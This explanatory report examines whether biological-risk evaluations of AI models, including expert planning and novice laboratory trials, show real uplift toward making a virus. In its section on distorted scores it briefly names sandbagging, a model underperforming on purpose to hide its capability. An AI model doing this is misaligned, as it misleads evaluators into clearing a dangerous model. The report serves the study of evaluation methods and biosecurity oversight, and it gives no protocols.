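High scores alone do not show that a model gives uplift. Most of the tests in these system cards measure a model working alone, whereas uplift depends on what people achieve with its help. Low scores are more informative, as long as the testers brought out the model's best performance. Trials with people measure uplift more directly, but the results of two of the most relevant trials seem to conflict. In one, experts wrote much better plans with Claude Opus 4.5 than with the internet alone. In the other, novices in a laboratory completed a series of tasks about as rarely with AI models as without them.

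### The steps from a score to harm

A high score means that a model would make an attack more likely only if all of these things are true:

- The score reflects what the model can do, and not a leaked answer or a fault in the test.
- The model is as good at the dangerous task as at the safe one that stands in for it.
- A person who lacks the skill can get the right help from the model, and can tell when the model is wrong.
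- The help still works when that person has to carry it out by hand.
- The person can get the materials and equipment and finish the rest of the project.
- Someone who wants to cause harm uses the model, and its safeguards do not stop them.

A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous capability only has to show that a model with that capability would have scored well.

A hypothetical example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before testing, that a model can give dangerous help. A model that can passes the test 95% of the time, and one that can't still passes 60% of the time because the test is easier than the real task. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to (0.2 × 0.05)/(0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to (0.2 × 0.95)/(0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 28%. Poor elicitation would make a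 fail less reassuring. If weak prompting lowered a dangerous model's pass rate to 70%, the chance after a fail would be about 16%.

Ho and Berg likewise think that a low score on a real biology benchmark is reassuring, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. Anthropic also uses some "rule-in" tests, which set a higher bar and require consistent success. If 60% of dangerous models and only 5% of harmless ones passed such a test, a pass would raise the chance that the model in the example is dangerous from 20% to 75%. Nobody knows these percentages for a real test, because there is no set of models known to be dangerous to try it on.

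### What can distort a score

*LILA (David Peinador Veiga)* describes several ways evaluations fail. Peinador Veiga wrote the page for people applying to be his fellows on the MATS programme, and it gives no details of the tests he built for the system cards. But several of his points match problems that developers have reported with tests of the same kind.

Peinador Veiga wants better methods for noticing when an evaluation no longer measures what its builders think it measures. One cause is saturation. Another is contamination, where the model has already seen the answers in training. A model might also underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, or evaluators may mistake a refusal, a formatting problem or a software bug for a lack of ability.

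Contamination raises a model's score, which may make the developer more cautious than necessary. Leaked answers probably raised scores on some of Faculty's computational biology tasks. Sandbagging, refusals and bugs lower the score, which is worse in a rule-out test because the developer may clear a dangerous model. Testing a helpful-only model avoids most refusals, and reading transcripts uncovers many bugs. Sandbagging is harder to catch, since a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one.

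The format of a test matters too. Peinador Veiga notes that multiple-choice questions are easy to grade but poor at testing complex, messy work. He considers long written answers and tasks with software tools more accurate, though he thinks even these will soon be too artificial. Most of the tests that Faculty helped build for Anthropic and Meta use one of these two formats.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of SecureBio's virology exam with one correct answer per question. It scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio then tested both models on the harder version, which Anthropic uses, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

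Peinador Veiga also points out that no set of tests can cover every risk. Evaluators use threat models to choose representative tasks, but the choice also depends on what data and tools they have and how capable the model is. He would like evaluators to state the assumptions that connect a result to a claim about real-world risk.

### Experts planning on paper

Anthropic says Faculty's tasks measure uplift less directly than a trial with people does. For Opus 4.5, it ran a trial designed by Deloitte in which PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step plan for reconstructing a difficult virus. One group had only the internet, and the other had an early version of Opus 4.5 without refusal training.

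Anthropic decided in advance to treat it as an important sign of growing capability if the group with the model averaged either more than twice the internet-only group's score or fewer than 4.5 critical failures per plan, out of a possible 18. The experts with Opus 4.5 met neither threshold, scoring 1.97 times as much as the internet-only group and averaging 5.8 critical failures.

The table compares this with the results for two earlier models. Dividing each group's score by its uplift gives the approximate internet-only score.

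| Model | Score with the model | Uplift | Internet-only score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 | 5.8 |

Anthropic gave both groups four days in the Opus 4.5 trial, up from two in the Opus 4 trial, and believes this is why the internet-only score was higher. A higher internet-only score is harder for a model to double. The difference between the two groups grew by almost half, from about 0.22 to 0.33, while the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97. The extra time makes it hard to say how much of that growth came from the better model.

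Opus 4.5 also narrowly missed the first threshold. An average score of 0.68 would have reached it, so a slightly different group of experts might have changed the outcome. Ho and Berg found an impossible threshold in another of Anthropic's trials, for Claude Opus 4. It was five times an internet-only score of 25%, or 125%.

The mark for critical failures was strict in a different way. Anthropic expected a single critical failure to make a plan unworkable. If a group exactly at the mark had an independent 25% chance of making each of the 18 possible failures, only 0.6% of its plans would avoid them all (0.75¹⁸). Failures probably cluster in the weaker plans, so the best plans may have been much closer to workable than the average suggests.

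### Novices in a laboratory

Anthropic warned that writing a good plan may have little to do with carrying it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of practical laboratory work at the non-profit Active Site. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks modelled the steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 participants had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

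Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

The trial was too small for such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with the models. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8%.

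Other measures slightly favoured the models. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although no difference was statistically significant among all participants. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group reached the step. Combining all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves a little less weight, but it is probably the best available estimate for mid-2025 models.

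### Why both trials can be right

Deloitte's rubric gave partial credit, so a plan could score well and still be useless. The laboratory trial instead measured whether participants completed the core tasks. Most of the expert plans would probably have failed by that standard too, since they contained several critical failures on average.

A trial that counts only the people who complete every task can also miss a real benefit. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing each of three tasks from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three then rises from 6.4% (0.4³) to 12.5% (0.5³). With about 76 people in each group, roughly five would complete all three without the model and ten with it. The difference is 6.1 percentage points with a standard error of 4.7, so a trial of that size would often fail to detect it.

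The participants also differed. An expert can ask a precise question and spot a bad answer that a novice may follow. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". On the cloning task, which involved choosing materials from a list, people with the models made their first requests sooner but were no more likely to get them right. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

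Some novices may also have used the models badly. Everyone had four hours of training beforehand, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Using the models more didn't predict success on the one task with enough data to check. Hong and colleagues concluded that benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained people, and that their trial may understate what more skilled users could achieve.

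Finally, the models were different. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, three months before Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

### Newer evidence

No randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models has been found. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examines why the mid-2025 models had helped so little. It uses participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and focuses on a decision that people could make entirely at a computer.

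Bad advice probably stopped some people in the AI group from completing the cloning task before their manual skills mattered. In the original data, 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate was 41%.

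Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is plausible, but the people who chose correctly may have been more able than the others, in which case 41% is too high for novices in general. Even if newer models answer the old questions better, novices might not have acted on those answers correctly.

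*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial that falls between the other two, with novices working only at a computer. Ten people without a science background took written tests, and 47 with a science background and some programming experience did the longer tasks. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about the trial, the models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most answers wrong.

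On SecureBio's virology exam, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 22% for expert virologists, according to the Hindustan Times. o3 had scored 44% by itself. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used other models, but it suggests that inexperienced users can fail to draw on a fair amount of a model's ability. A developer that estimates uplift from the model's score alone would miss this.

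Laboratory trials are slow, which makes it hard to keep up with new models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that this one took a team of four more than a year. Trials do not necessarily cost more than sets of questions, however. This one cost $1.9 million, while METR puts the virology exam at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, at $2.9 million.

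### Criticism of the tests

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies for the research institute Epoch AI in June 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Two of the three most common sets were already largely saturated, and Ho and Berg argued that such questions almost always leave out the complications of real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, makes a similar criticism, that images chosen for scientific papers may be less ambiguous than what scientists see every day. It therefore introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments.

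Ho and Berg also noted that the tests barely cover the two obstacles that sceptics consider most important, manual skill and access to a laboratory. But they were not sure the sceptics were right, because virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, where they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

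The results of the Active Site trial partly support both sides. Over half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher, but very few people completed all three core tasks. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in switching on its ASL-3 safeguards, because the tests could not rule out the danger.

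### Criticism of the reporting

Outsiders can judge a test only if the developer describes it properly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and proposed a standard for these descriptions in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Developers following STREAM report, among other things, how many questions a test contains, who graded it, how the testers prompted the model, and what result would rule a capability in or out. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

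Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part. None met the other seven, which include giving full details of elicitation and stating what evidence would disprove the developer's conclusion. Individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23 at least partly, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

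If developers worry that publishing more would help attackers, STREAM lets them instead show the sensitive details to an independent body, which then vouches for the test. Many of the missing details are also harmless to publish. One of STREAM's criteria, for example, is whether a developer has compared its automated grader with human graders, and Meta could have published that comparison for its Bottlenecks suite without revealing any of the tasks.

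However, a good mark under STREAM would not show that a test measures uplift well. McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test itself. Its first version also leaves out trials with people, so the review doesn't cover the most direct evidence in Anthropic's report.

### From uplift to an attack

Even a large, well-run laboratory trial would leave out part of what an attacker has to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into a single project. Real attackers would have to work without these simplifications, though they might have more time and stronger motivation than a paid volunteer.

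There are only estimates for this last step. Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to translate uplift in a test into uplift in the real world, and admits that it is unsure how the two relate. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak with a hypothetical future version of the Active Site trial in which models made novices five times as successful. Such forecasts are easy to get wrong. Before the original trial's results were known, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did.
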